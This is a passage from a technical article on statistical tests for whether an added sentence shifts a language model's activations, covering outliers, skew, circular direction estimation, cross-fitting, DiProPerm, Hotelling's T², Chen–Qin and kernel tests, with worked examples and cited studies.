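The t-test gives a t of 1.99 and a p-value of 0.048, which is just significant. The huge values raise the standard deviation along with the mean, so they can't make t arbitrarily large. If k differences of similar size and the same sign are much larger than all the others, t is close to √k. One such query therefore gives a t of about 1, however extreme it is, and four are enough to reach the usual significance threshold.

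The sign-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The four large differences have the same sign in 2 patterns out of 16, and in half of those the small differences make the total larger in magnitude than the observed one. In effect, the test uses only four observations. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.6, because the four largest ranks are only slightly larger than the ranks just below them.

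Which answer is right depends on the question. If such queries make up 2% of the source, the mean over the whole source does differ from zero. But an experimenter who reported that "the sentence shifts activations by 0.4" would describe almost none of her queries.

Outliers can also hide a real shift. Replacing one difference in the running example with +20 raises the mean from 0.2 to 0.3 but lowers t from 6.3 to 2.9, because the standard deviation more than triples. The p-value rises from two in a billion to 0.004, even though the new value lies in the same direction as the shift. The Wilcoxon result barely changes.

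More surprisingly, the sign-flip test also keeps nearly all its power, because it compares the observed mean with means that contain the same outlier. Among the patterns where the outlier is positive, the other 199 differences almost never add up to as much as they did in the data. The advantage doesn't come from a better statistic. Flipping signs leaves every squared difference unchanged, so ranking the patterns by t or by the mean gives the same order, as *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) points out for a more general setting.

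A plot of the 200 projected differences would show either situation. If the experimenter wants to exclude extreme queries, she should choose the exclusion rule before seeing which way their differences point, and report the result with and without those queries.

### Skewed differences

Suppose the sentence lowers the projection of 90% of queries by 0.1 and raises that of the other 10% by 0.9. The mean change is exactly zero, so a test of the mean should be significant in 5% of experiments. With 200 queries, the t-test is significant in about 7%, mostly in the downward direction. When a sample happens to contain few of the large increases, its mean and standard deviation are both too low, and both errors make t more negative.

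The sign-flip test has about the same error rate here because its guarantee depends on symmetry, which doesn't hold. Both tests can fail badly with small samples. In 12% of experiments with 20 queries, the sample includes none of the 10% of queries whose difference is positive. Every difference is then −0.1, and both tests wrongly reject the null hypothesis decisively.

More queries solve the problem for these two tests. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flip test's error rate approaches the intended level as the sample grows, even when the values are very skewed. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* reaches a similar conclusion for independent values with a mean of zero, provided no single value remains influential as the sample grows.

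The Wilcoxon test becomes more misleading about the average as queries are added. In a typical sample of 200, the 20 positive differences have the highest ranks, but the 180 negative ones outweigh them, and the sum of positive ranks falls more than seven standard deviations below the value expected under symmetry. The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis, because the differences are not symmetric about zero. It would be a mistake to read this result as a downward shift of the average, although most queries do move down.

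When the differences look skewed and the experimenter wants to test their mean, a bootstrap can improve the t-test. She subtracts the mean from every projected difference, so that the null hypothesis holds for the adjusted values. She draws 200 of them at random with replacement, computes t, and repeats this several thousand times. She then compares her original t with these values instead of with the t distribution. *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis* (2010) finds that, for skewed data, this approximates the test's true error rate better than the normal distribution does.

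*Student's t-test without symmetry conditions* shows that any distribution with mean zero, however lopsided, is a mixture of two-valued distributions that also have mean zero. Each value therefore has a partner on the other side of zero. In the example, −0.1 and +0.9 are partners, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Where the sign-flip test reverses a value's sign, a test could instead swap the value for its partner. But the analyst would have to know or estimate how lopsided the distribution is, which makes this method harder to apply than the bootstrap.

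### Opposite shifts that cancel

In the last case, the sentence raises the projection by an average of 0.5 for half the queries and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. Within each half, the differences again have a standard deviation of 0.447. The overall mean is zero and the distribution is symmetric about zero, so the null hypothesis of all three tests is true. Each test is therefore significant about 5% of the time, even though the sentence has a larger effect on a typical query than in the running example.

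No test of the mean along this direction can detect such an effect, however many queries the experimenter records. She can find it if she knows what separates the two halves. For example, announcing an evaluation might shift the activations one way for harmful requests and the other way for harmless ones. If she had decided beforehand to test the two kinds separately, with 100 queries of each, she would get a t of about +11 for one and −11 for the other. Without such a grouping, two humps in the histogram of differences would be a warning. A single wide hump is harder to interpret, because a neutral sentence of the same length might spread the differences just as much.

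Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how often averages hide such deviations. They asked models about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, each presented in many ways, including paraphrases, format changes, added context and translations. For every item, they averaged the activations over all the questions of one type. They then looked for cases where the activation for a single question was far from the original question's activation but the average was close to it.

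Such cases were rare. Among items the model had answered correctly in their original form, they made up 0.289% of observations in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.116% in Qwen2.5-7B, two Alibaba models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. About 1.2% and 0.5% of items had at least one such case. When Shi and colleagues required the average to be even closer to the original, the rates fell to 0.030% and zero.

Milder masking was common. Of the observations in the top tenth by individual deviation, 34.9% in the smaller model and 21.7% in the larger one were outside the top tenth by the average. An average can therefore be a poor guide to which items changed most, even if it seldom hides a large change completely.

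These rates can't simply be applied to the experiment with 200 queries, because Shi and colleagues averaged over versions of one question, whereas she averages over different questions, which leave more room for responses in opposite directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives some idea of what happens across topics. It represents the end of each conversation between two models as a vector of 384 numbers and measures how far it has drifted from the line between the two models' usual end points. This drift averaged 0.817 when calculated topic by topic. Averaging the end points over topics first reduced it to 0.550, because drifts in different directions partly cancelled.

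The order of averaging also changed which model seemed to pull the other towards itself in 7 of 17 pairings. This reversal can't occur in the paired test, because the order of projecting and averaging makes no difference there. But opposing shifts cancel out in both analyses. These vectors describe whole conversations, not activations, so the figures show only that cancellation across topics can be substantial, not how large it would be inside a model.

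## When the direction is estimated from the data being tested

Suppose an experimenter computes the centroid difference from her 200 matched pairs and then projects those same pairs onto it. With 4,096 entries per activation, this gives a t of about 64 even if the added sentence has no effect. Using a held-out direction avoids this problem but requires extra recordings.

### Why the average always comes out positive

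Each query has a difference vector, which is its activation with the sentence minus its activation without it. The average of the 200 difference vectors is the centroid difference. Their projections onto the direction of the centroid difference average exactly its length, and in the two-dimensional example both were 5. A length can't be negative, so the average projection is positive for any data in which the centroids differ. Swapping the two conditions would reverse both the difference vectors and the direction, so the average projection in the example would still be 5.

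The individual projected differences tend to be positive too, because each query helps to set the direction. Suppose the difference vectors are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 4,096 entries. The centroid difference includes 1/200 of each query's own difference vector. The dot product of the query's vector with this share is always positive, at about 4,096/200, or 20.5. The other 199 queries add a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 4.5. All 200 projected differences would therefore almost certainly be positive, and a histogram of them would appear to show a very consistent effect.

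### The size of the error

The exact distribution of t is easy to derive if the noise is isotropic and normal, meaning that the p entries of each difference vector are independent and normal with the same variance σ². With n queries, t along the centroid difference is √n times the length of that difference, divided by the standard deviation of the difference vectors' projections onto it.

In the numerator, averaging n queries gives each entry of the centroid difference a variance of σ²/n, and multiplying by √n restores the variance to σ². The squared numerator is therefore the sum of p independent squares, each with mean σ², so its mean is pσ².

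The denominator uses the deviations of the difference vectors from their average. For normal data, these deviations are independent of the average, so the choice of direction doesn't affect them. The variance of the projected differences therefore behaves like an ordinary sample variance, with mean σ² and n − 1 degrees of freedom.

t²/p is therefore the ratio of two independent estimates of σ², and it follows an F distribution with p and n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is centred close to 1. So t is about √p, or 64 for 4,096 entries. With 200 queries, t would fall between about 58 and 71 in 95% of experiments.

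More queries do not reduce the error, because the centroid difference and its standard error shrink in the same proportion. Fewer dimensions do reduce it, but a small number is enough to make the test unreliable. The table shows how often pure noise gives a significant result with 200 queries and the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

| Entries | √p | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
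| 2 | 1.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 2 | 42% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 100% |

With one entry, the only thing to estimate is whether the direction points up or down, and a two-sided test already allows for that.

The error also hides real effects. In the running example, testing along the true direction gives a t of 6.3. If the noise is isotropic, a shift of that size raises the average t along the tested pairs' own centroid difference only from 64 to 64.3. Because t varies by about 3 from one experiment to the next, the experimenter could not detect the shift by subtracting 64 from the observed t.

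The same thing happens without matching. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (Yang, Hannig and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the length of the centroid difference for two separate groups. With 200 samples in each group and no real difference, that length would be about 6.4 standard deviations. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows that the t-statistic along the centroid difference grows with the square root of the number of entries.

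Hai and Li (2026) measured the inflation in a simulation in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a paper on using linear classifiers, or probes, to look for social biases in language models' activations. With 300 samples of 768 entries and no real difference between the groups, they estimated the separation along the best direction, which corresponds to d. The estimate was 3.24 when they used the same samples to find the direction and measure the separation, and 0.50 when they used separate halves. A real separation of 3.24 would be enough to classify about 95% of samples correctly.

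### Correlated noise and the effective dimension

Noise in real activations is larger in some directions than in others. Hai and Li found that directions unrelated to the labels dominated the variance in the models they studied. The centroid difference then leans towards the noisiest directions, where averages stray furthest from zero.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the difference vectors, and tr Σ the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the total variance. The squared length of the centroid difference, multiplied by n, averages tr Σ. The variance of the projected differences along it is roughly tr(Σ²) / tr Σ. Dividing the first by the second gives

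t² ≈ (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

The right-hand side, called the effective dimension, measures how many directions the noise is effectively spread across. It equals p for isotropic noise and 1 if all the noise lies along a single line.

Suppose 10 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The total variance is 5,086 and tr(Σ²) is 104,086, so the effective dimension is about 249. A typical t for pure noise is then around 16, which is much less than 64 but still far above the usual thresholds for significance.

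With 200 queries, an estimate of the effective dimension from the sample covariance matrix can't exceed 199. For isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 190, while the true value is 4,096. A better method takes the dot product of the difference vectors for each pair of different queries. When the shift is small, the average square of these dot products estimates tr(Σ²). The average squared length of a difference vector estimates tr Σ.

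### The same error in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons et al., 2009) defines double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. Double dipping invalidates a test unless the selection and the result are independent under the null hypothesis.

A brain scan measures activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers often analyse only those that seem to respond to the experiment. In effect, they give each voxel a weight of 0 or 1. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also count continuous weighting as selection. This includes the centroid difference, which gives each entry of an activation its own weight.

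They demonstrated the problem with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two tasks. They used all the scans to choose voxels that differed between conditions, then divided the scans into training and test sets. A simple classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

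Choosing the voxels without the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had made the spurious difference between tasks look as convincing as the real difference between kinds of object.

Milder selection biases the test less. In one simulation, a brain region was equally active under conditions A and B, and voxels were chosen by comparing A with a third condition. Voxels were more likely to be chosen if noise had raised their response to A, so a later comparison of A with B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs.

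Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues noted that the distortion may have been small or may not have affected the main claim, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong.

The choice of subgroups can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a set of neurons after an intervention, then split the neurons into two groups by their activity before the intervention and find that the groups respond differently.

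The experimenter could make this mistake even with a held-out direction. Suppose the sentence has no effect, and she splits her 200 queries into a low half and a high half by their projections without it. If the projections with and without the sentence have a correlation of 0.9, the low group will rise by an average of 0.08 standard deviations and the high group will fall by the same amount, because extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Comparing the two groups' changes would give a t of about 2.6. She should split the queries by something other than their projections, such as whether the request is harmful.

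The sign-flip test remains valid along a direction estimated from the tested pairs if swapping the labels within any pair leaves that direction unchanged. Two such directions are the main axis of variation among the averages of the two activations in each pair, and the main axis of the difference vectors, computed without first subtracting their mean. But these axes follow the largest variation, which may be unrelated to a shift as small as 0.2.

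### Splitting the queries once

The simplest remedy is to split the data. Before looking at the activations, the experimenter randomly assigns each query to an estimation set or a test set, keeping the two members of a pair together. She then computes the direction from the estimation set alone and runs the paired test on the test set.

The direction is now a fixed vector when she applies it to the test set, so the false-positive rate is the same as for a direction chosen in advance. She also expects a positive average based on the estimation set, so she may use a one-sided test if she decides on it beforehand. She should also use only the estimation set to make any other choice that depends on the results, such as which layer to use. She should split the data only once, since trying several splits and reporting the best would be another form of selection.

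The cost is that the estimated direction is partly noise. With n pairs for estimation, m pairs for testing and isotropic noise, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about

d_z / √(d_z² + p/n),

and the expected t is √m × d_z times this cosine. The table applies the formula to the running example, where d_z is 0.447.

| Pairs to estimate | Pairs to test | Cosine | Expected t | Expected t along the true direction |
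|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 20 |

With 200 pairs in each set, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the shift only about 15% of the time, so failing to detect it would be very weak evidence against a shift. For 80% power, she would need about 810 pairs in each set, compared with about 31 pairs in total if she knew the direction.

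Larger shifts, such as those in the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues, are much easier to detect. In the running example with isotropic noise, two directions estimated from separate sets of 200 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.01. The experimenter can therefore split her estimation set in two and compare the directions estimated from each half. If they are nearly orthogonal, her test probably has little power.

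When the noise is correlated, the loss in expected t from splitting the data depends on the direction of the shift. The example with 10 directions of variance 100 shows this, with d_z kept at 0.447 along the true direction and 200 pairs in each set. If the shift lies along one of the 10 noisy directions, the expected t is about 5.6, close to the ideal 6.3. If it lies along one of the quieter directions, the expected t is only about 0.1, because noise from the 10 noisy directions dominates the estimate. The effective dimension is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough by itself to predict the loss.

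### Using every query for both purposes

Cross-fitting is meant to avoid wasting data by using every query both to estimate a direction and to test for a difference. The experimenter divides the queries into several groups, or folds, and projects each fold onto the centroid difference of all the others. In leave-one-out, the extreme version, each fold is a single query. With 200 pairs, she computes 200 directions, each from 199 queries, and projects the remaining query's difference vector onto it.

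Each query's difference is now projected onto a direction estimated without that query, so the average result for pure noise is zero. But the 200 projected differences are not independent, which violates an assumption of the ordinary t-test.

The two-dimensional example shows how strong the dependence can be. The difference vectors for its four queries are (5, 0), (0, 5), (5, 5) and (2, 6). Queries 1 and 2 average (2.5, 2.5), and queries 3 and 4 average (3.5, 5.5). Without rescaling the directions to length one, projecting queries 1 and 2 onto the second average gives 17.5 and 27.5, and projecting queries 3 and 4 onto the first gives 25 and 20. Both pairs must average 22.5, because each average equals the dot product of (2.5, 2.5) and (3.5, 5.5). Exchanging the two halves therefore repeats the same result, but a t-test on all four numbers would count it as additional evidence.

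In leave-one-out, the repetition is spread over all the queries. The projected differences for queries 1 and 2 both include the product of those queries' difference vectors. The same is true of every other pair, so each product appears twice in the total. For pure noise, the correlation between any two projected differences is only 1/(n − 1), or 1/199 here. But each one is correlated with 199 others, and together these correlations double the variance of the average.

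The ordinary standard error does not account for this doubling. When the noise has many effective dimensions, t is roughly normal with a variance of 2 instead of 1, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 17% of the time if it is two-sided and about 12% if it is one-sided. The doubling occurs with any number of folds, because every product between queries in different folds appears twice. Dividing t by √2 corrects the error rate in this high-dimensional case, but not when the noise has only a few effective dimensions, because t is then far from normal.

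Hai and Li found similar inflation in a cross-validated test of AUC. They trained logistic-regression probes on four fifths of the data, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated until every sample had a score. They repeated this with five random divisions of the data and averaged the results. If a fixed rule had scored the samples, the AUC for unrelated labels would have a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)),

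where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of samples in the two groups. With 150 in each, σ₀ is 0.033.

They checked whether this held by running their whole procedure on random features that contained no information about the labels. The actual standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, and a one-sided test at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis 6.7% to 11% of the time. Treating the five random divisions as independent experiments raised the false-positive rate to between 22% and 37%.

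They therefore replaced σ₀ with 1.4σ₀, which lowered the rate to between 1.7% and 4.1% in all but one setting. In that setting, they had deliberately drawn more samples than were available, so the data contained duplicates, and the corrected test still rejected 12% of the time.

Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest inflation they had measured, with some margin. It happens to be almost exactly √2, but the √2 from the leave-one-out calculation need not apply to their analysis, which uses a different probe and a different statistic. The inflation they measured was smaller than √2. Running the whole analysis on data with no effect, as they did, is more widely useful than the particular factor.

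### Estimating the direction again after every relabelling

The direction-projection-permutation test, or DiProPerm, allows the direction to fit noise in the data, but it also fits a direction to the comparison data in the same way, so both results include the effect of fitting noise. Wei and colleagues describe the test for two unmatched groups in three steps.

1. Direction: train a linear classifier on the two groups and take the direction along which it separates them. The centroid difference is the simplest choice.
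2. Projection: project all the samples onto this direction and compute a statistic, such as the difference between the two averages.
3. Permutation: shuffle the group labels, find a new direction from the shuffled labels, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the original.

Wei and colleagues show why the shuffling step is needed with two groups of 50 samples, all drawn from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. Projections onto the classifier's direction separate the groups cleanly, but after the labels are shuffled and the classifier is refitted, the new projections separate the shuffled groups just as well.

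Projections of real data can be equally misleading. In a comparison of gene activity in two subtypes of breast cancer among 50 patients, the projections did not overlap at all, yet the difference was not significant under DiProPerm. In a second comparison, among 80 patients, the groups overlapped slightly and the difference was highly significant.

For matched pairs, the experimenter should swap labels only within a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's whole difference vector.

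1. She averages the 200 difference vectors and records the length of the result.
2. She reverses each whole vector with probability one half, averages them again, and records the new length.
3. She repeats the second step many times and computes the p-value as in the sign-flip test, counting the new lengths that are at least as large as the original.

No explicit projection is necessary, because the average projected difference along the centroid difference is simply its length.

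In the two-dimensional example, the average of the four difference vectors has a length of 5. Reversing the second and third vectors gives (5, 0), (0, −5), (−5, −5) and (2, 6), which average (0.5, −1), with a length of 1.1. There are 16 sign patterns, but reversing all four vectors leaves the length unchanged, so only eight lengths need checking. Lengths cannot be negative, so the test compares their sizes. The original is the largest, and the other seven range from 1.1 to 4.0. Two of the 16 patterns give the original length, so the p-value is again 2/16, or 0.125.

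The test has to reverse whole difference vectors and recompute the direction each time. Suppose the experimenter instead computed the direction once from the tested pairs and flipped only the signs of the projected differences. In 4,096 dimensions, all 200 projected differences would be positive even if the data were pure noise, so flipping any of them would lower the average. The original average would then be higher than practically every flipped one, producing a false positive with the smallest p-value the number of flips allows.

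If the directions are not rescaled, testing the leave-one-out average with sign flips instead of a t-test gives exactly the same p-value as the paired DiProPerm test. Without rescaling, the leave-one-out average depends only on the length of the centroid difference and the lengths of the individual difference vectors. Flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its length, so both statistics rank the sign patterns in the same order.

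The next table compares the methods for 400 matched pairs in total, with isotropic noise and the shift from the running example. For DiProPerm, the result is how many standard deviations the squared length is above its average under random sign flips. For the other methods, the result is t.

| Source of the direction | Average result with no shift | Average result with the shift | False positives, two-sided 5% test |
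|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 0 | 8.9 | 5% |
| The tested pairs themselves | 64 | 65 | 100% |
| Single split, 200 and 200 | 0 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Leave-one-out, ordinary t-test | 0 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Paired DiProPerm | 0 | 0.9 | 5% (one-sided by design) |

DiProPerm needs about 1,150 pairs for 80% power, compared with about 1,600 for a single split with a one-sided test. Both need far more than the 31 pairs required when the direction is known, because no analysis can recover all the information that knowing the direction would provide. However, the split gives the experimenter a fixed direction that she can test again on new queries.

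### What the relabelling test guarantees

DiProPerm is exact when the two groups have the same distribution, because the labels are then arbitrary and the original statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the relabelled ones. Allmon, Marron and Hudgens (2020) note in *diproperm*, which describes their software for the test, that this holds at any sample size. It also holds for any number of entries and any way of choosing the direction.

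But two groups can have the same average and different distributions. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (Lu and Qiao, 2018) lists equal distributions and equal averages as separate null hypotheses. An added sentence might make activations more variable without shifting their average. In that case, whether DiProPerm gives false positives for a difference in averages depends on the statistic and the group sizes.

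Wei and colleagues prove that, for normal data and groups of equal size, relabelling does not change the distribution of the difference between the projected averages, even if the groups have different covariances. In their simulations, the false-positive rate with this statistic stayed near 5%. Using t instead did not work, because relabelling mixes samples from the wider and narrower distributions. This raises the variance of the projections within each new group and lowers t, so the original t looks too large by comparison. The discrepancy grows with the number of entries.

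Even when the test uses only the difference between averages, relabelling can mislead if the groups differ in both size and variance. Suppose two groups have the same true average, but one has 50 samples with a variance of 4 in every entry and the other has 100 samples with a variance of 1. Each entry of the centroid difference then has a variance of 4/50 + 1/100, or 0.09. Relabelling mixes the groups, giving both an average variance of 2, so the variance of each entry of the centroid difference falls to about 2/50 + 2/100, or 0.06. With thousands of entries, the original centroid difference would almost always be longer than the relabelled ones, and the test would report a false shift. If the larger group had the larger variance, the test would instead miss real shifts.

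The paired version avoids this problem because every query appears once in each condition. It is exact if each difference vector is as likely as its opposite. If the activations in each pair are jointly normal, equal averages guarantee this, even if the sentence changes their spread. Both the length and t are then valid statistics. If the difference vectors are skewed, the test is only approximate, as it was for a single direction. Flipping signs preserves the variance of the products between different queries, so the approximation should be good with many pairs, as long as a few queries don't dominate.

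The choice of relabellings also matters. When two groups differ greatly, an uneven shuffle keeps most of one original group together, so the relabelled centroid difference still contains part of the real shift. Yang and colleagues measure evidence by how many standard deviations the original statistic is above the average relabelled one. In their simulations, uneven shuffles could make this measure fall as the true difference grew. They recommend balanced relabellings, in which each new group takes half its members from each original group.

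This advice suits comparisons between very large differences, where every p-value is as small as the number of relabellings allows, but not tests for a small shift. Yang and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that balanced relabellings make p-values too small, and they found little or no benefit from them when the difference was weak. The software by Allmon and colleagues nevertheless uses 1,000 balanced relabellings by default, so its default test isn't guaranteed to be exact. An experimenter looking for a shift of 0.2 should select the unrestricted option or, with matched pairs, flip each difference vector independently.

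## Tests on the whole vector and tests based on classifiers

An experimenter with no direction in mind can test all 4,096 entries of her difference vectors together. The paired DiProPerm test does this, because the length of the centroid difference depends on every entry. Statisticians have other tests of this kind, but machine-learning researchers more often train a classifier and check whether it does better than guessing.

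### Hotelling's T²

Harold Hotelling extended the t-test to vectors in 1931. Let D̄ be the average of n difference vectors and S their sample covariance matrix. His statistic is

T² = n × D̄ᵀ S⁻¹ D̄.

When the difference vectors have one entry, T² is the square of the ordinary t statistic. With more entries, it is the largest t² that any direction gives on the tested pairs, and its null distribution accounts for the search over directions. Under the null hypothesis, if the difference vectors are normal, T² × (n − p) / (p(n − 1)) follows an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom.

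The factor S⁻¹ removes correlated noise, as linear discriminant analysis does.

S is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million separate values when activations have 4,096 entries. If n is only slightly larger than p, S greatly underestimates the noise in some directions, and S⁻¹ gives those directions the most weight. If n is no larger than p, all the differences have the same projection onto some direction. The standard deviation of those projections is zero and t is infinite, so T² is undefined and the experimenter with 200 pairs can't compute it.

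Power drops well before that point. The table shows the chance of detecting the running example's shift with 200 pairs and isotropic noise if the activations had fewer entries. The last column is for a test that uses only the length of D̄.

| Entries | Hotelling's T² | Length of D̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 51% | 80% |
| 190 | 9% | 61% |

### Leaving out the covariance matrix

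In 1996 Zhidong Bai and Hewa Saranadasa proposed dropping S⁻¹. For two groups with averages X̄₁ and X̄₂, sizes n₁ and n₂, and a pooled covariance matrix S, their statistic is

M = ‖X̄₁ − X̄₂‖² − (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × tr S.

The subtracted term is an estimate of what noise adds to the squared length, so M averages the squared length of the true shift.

Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, removed the noise more directly. The squared length of an average is a sum of dot products between observations, including each observation's product with itself. Those self-products are what produced a t of 64 when the tested pairs supplied their own direction. Chen and Qin leave them out. For matched pairs with difference vectors D₁ to Dₙ, their statistic is

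F = (sum of Dᵢ · Dⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)).

In the two-dimensional example, the difference vectors are (5, 0), (0, 5), (5, 5) and (2, 6). The dot products of the six pairs of vectors are 0, 25, 10, 25, 30 and 40, which average 21.7. The squared length of the centroid difference is 25, so noise accounts for an estimated 3.3 of it. For matched pairs, Bai and Saranadasa's correction subtracts the same noise estimate, so the two tests differ only in how they estimate the variance.

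If there is no shift, F has a mean of zero and a variance of about 2 tr(Σ²)/n². For a small shift μ, its expected value in standard deviations is therefore

z ≈ n‖μ‖² / √(2 tr(Σ²)).

In the running example's isotropic case, if the noise in each entry is 1, ‖μ‖² is 0.2 and tr(Σ²) is 4,096. With 4,000 pairs, z is about 8.8. Using 2,000 pairs to estimate a direction and the other 2,000 to test it gives an expected t of only about 6, because the split uses only the products between queries in different halves, which are about half of all the products. With 200 pairs, z is 0.44, so the test would almost certainly fail to detect the shift.

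F is the leave-one-out average without rescaled directions, so a sign-flip test on it gives the same p-value as paired DiProPerm. Chen and Qin add a normal approximation that needs no flips and has no minimum p-value. The approximation requires tr(Σ⁴) to be small compared with the square of tr(Σ²), which rules out noise dominated by a few directions. For isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, the ratio is 0.0002. In the example with 10 directions of variance 100, the ratio is 0.09 and a nominal 5% test using the approximation gives false positives nearly 7% of the time, so sign flips are safer in that case.

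Chen and Qin tried their test on gene activity in 37 patients with one type of leukaemia and 42 with another, using sets of up to about 2,100 genes. Of 575 gene sets linked to biological processes, 259 differed significantly between the two types after a correction for multiple testing. They then split the 42 patients at random into two halves and compared the halves with the same test. The p-values were spread much more evenly, as they should be when there is no difference. An experimenter can run the same check by comparing two random halves of her recordings made without the added sentence.

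### Differences that averages miss

A kernel test can also detect changes in the spread or shape of a distribution. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two activations are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²), is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between two activations grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within one condition plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them.

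Suppose a projection is −1 or +1 without the added sentence and −3 or +3 with it, each equally often. Both means are zero, so no test of the mean can detect the difference. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the average similarity is 0.509 within the first condition, 0.500 within the second and 0.009 between them. The squared MMD is therefore 0.99. If the two distributions were identical, all three average similarities would be equal and the squared MMD would be zero.

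With the dot product as the kernel, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two centroids, so Chen and Qin's test is a kernel test with the simplest kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Witness Two-Sample Test* that this lets the test detect any difference in the limit of unlimited data, but that its power with a real sample depends heavily on the kernel.

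The choice is harder in high dimensions. With independent noise in 4,096 entries, the squared distances between activations vary by only about 2%. Over this narrow range, a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth matches the typical distance is almost a linear function of squared distance. If it were exactly linear, the test statistic would depend only on the difference in averages. The test can still detect a small increase in the variance of every entry, because that shifts all the distances in the same direction, but it is barely sensitive to a large increase in variance along one direction.

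For matched pairs, the experimenter again gets the p-value by swapping labels within each pair, but the null hypothesis is now that such a swap does not change the distribution.

### A study of both centroids and covariances

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, looked for differences in both the average and the spread of activations. They compared three pairs of text types, with 100 sentences of each type: computer science and Shakespeare, information security and the theory of computation, and hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. They averaged each sentence's final-layer activations over all its tokens, separately in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and BERT-large, an older and much smaller model from Google.

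The centroid comparison used the ratio of the distance between types to the average distance within a type. With cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between activations, this ratio was between 1.36 and 1.51 for the two academic comparisons and 1.012 for the tweets in both models.

To compare spread, they reduced the activations to their 50 main axes of variation and measured the distance between the two covariance matrices, relative to the matrices' average size. They then repeated the measurement for each of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The academic comparisons were significant at p < 0.001 in both models. For the tweets, the p-value was 0.025 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.130 in BERT. Adding a classification instruction before each tweet did not lower the p-values, which were 0.058 and 0.165.

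Ponde and colleagues concluded that neither the location nor the shape of the activations reliably distinguished hateful tweets. Their evidence about location is weak because they tested only the covariances for significance. A small average shift produces a ratio close to 1. In the running example, the ratio of ordinary distances would be about 1.000002, even though the paired test along the true direction gives a t of 6.3.

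Whether a ratio of 1.012 reflects a real shift depends on whether the average distance within a type included each sentence's zero distance to itself. With 100 sentences per type, including those zeros would by itself raise the ratio to 1.010. If they were left out, and the noise had an effective dimension of 20, a ratio of 1.012 would be almost four standard deviations above chance. Chen and Qin's two-group test on the same activations would show whether the shift is real.

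The academic results have a different weakness. When the two centroids are far apart, each shuffled group mixes both types, so the groups' covariance matrices are large and similar. The difference between the original matrices can then look unusually large even if the two types have the same spread. Subtracting each type's own centroid before shuffling largely avoids this problem.

### Testing whether a probe beats chance

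For the experiment with 200 queries, many researchers would train a probe on part of the data and test whether its accuracy on the rest is above 50%. This is a valid test of whether the conditions differ if the test data are separate, but it wastes information. The probe gives each activation a score, and accuracy records only which side of the threshold the score falls on, not how far from the threshold it is.

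For a fixed direction and a small d, with N test activations split equally between the conditions, the difference between the average scores is expected to be d√N/2 standard errors from zero, and the accuracy d√N/√(2π) standard errors above 50%. The first is larger by a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25, so the accuracy test needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many test activations for the same power. With 200 separate queries per condition and a d of 0.2, the expected t from comparing averages is 2.0, while the expected accuracy of 54% is 1.6 standard errors above chance.

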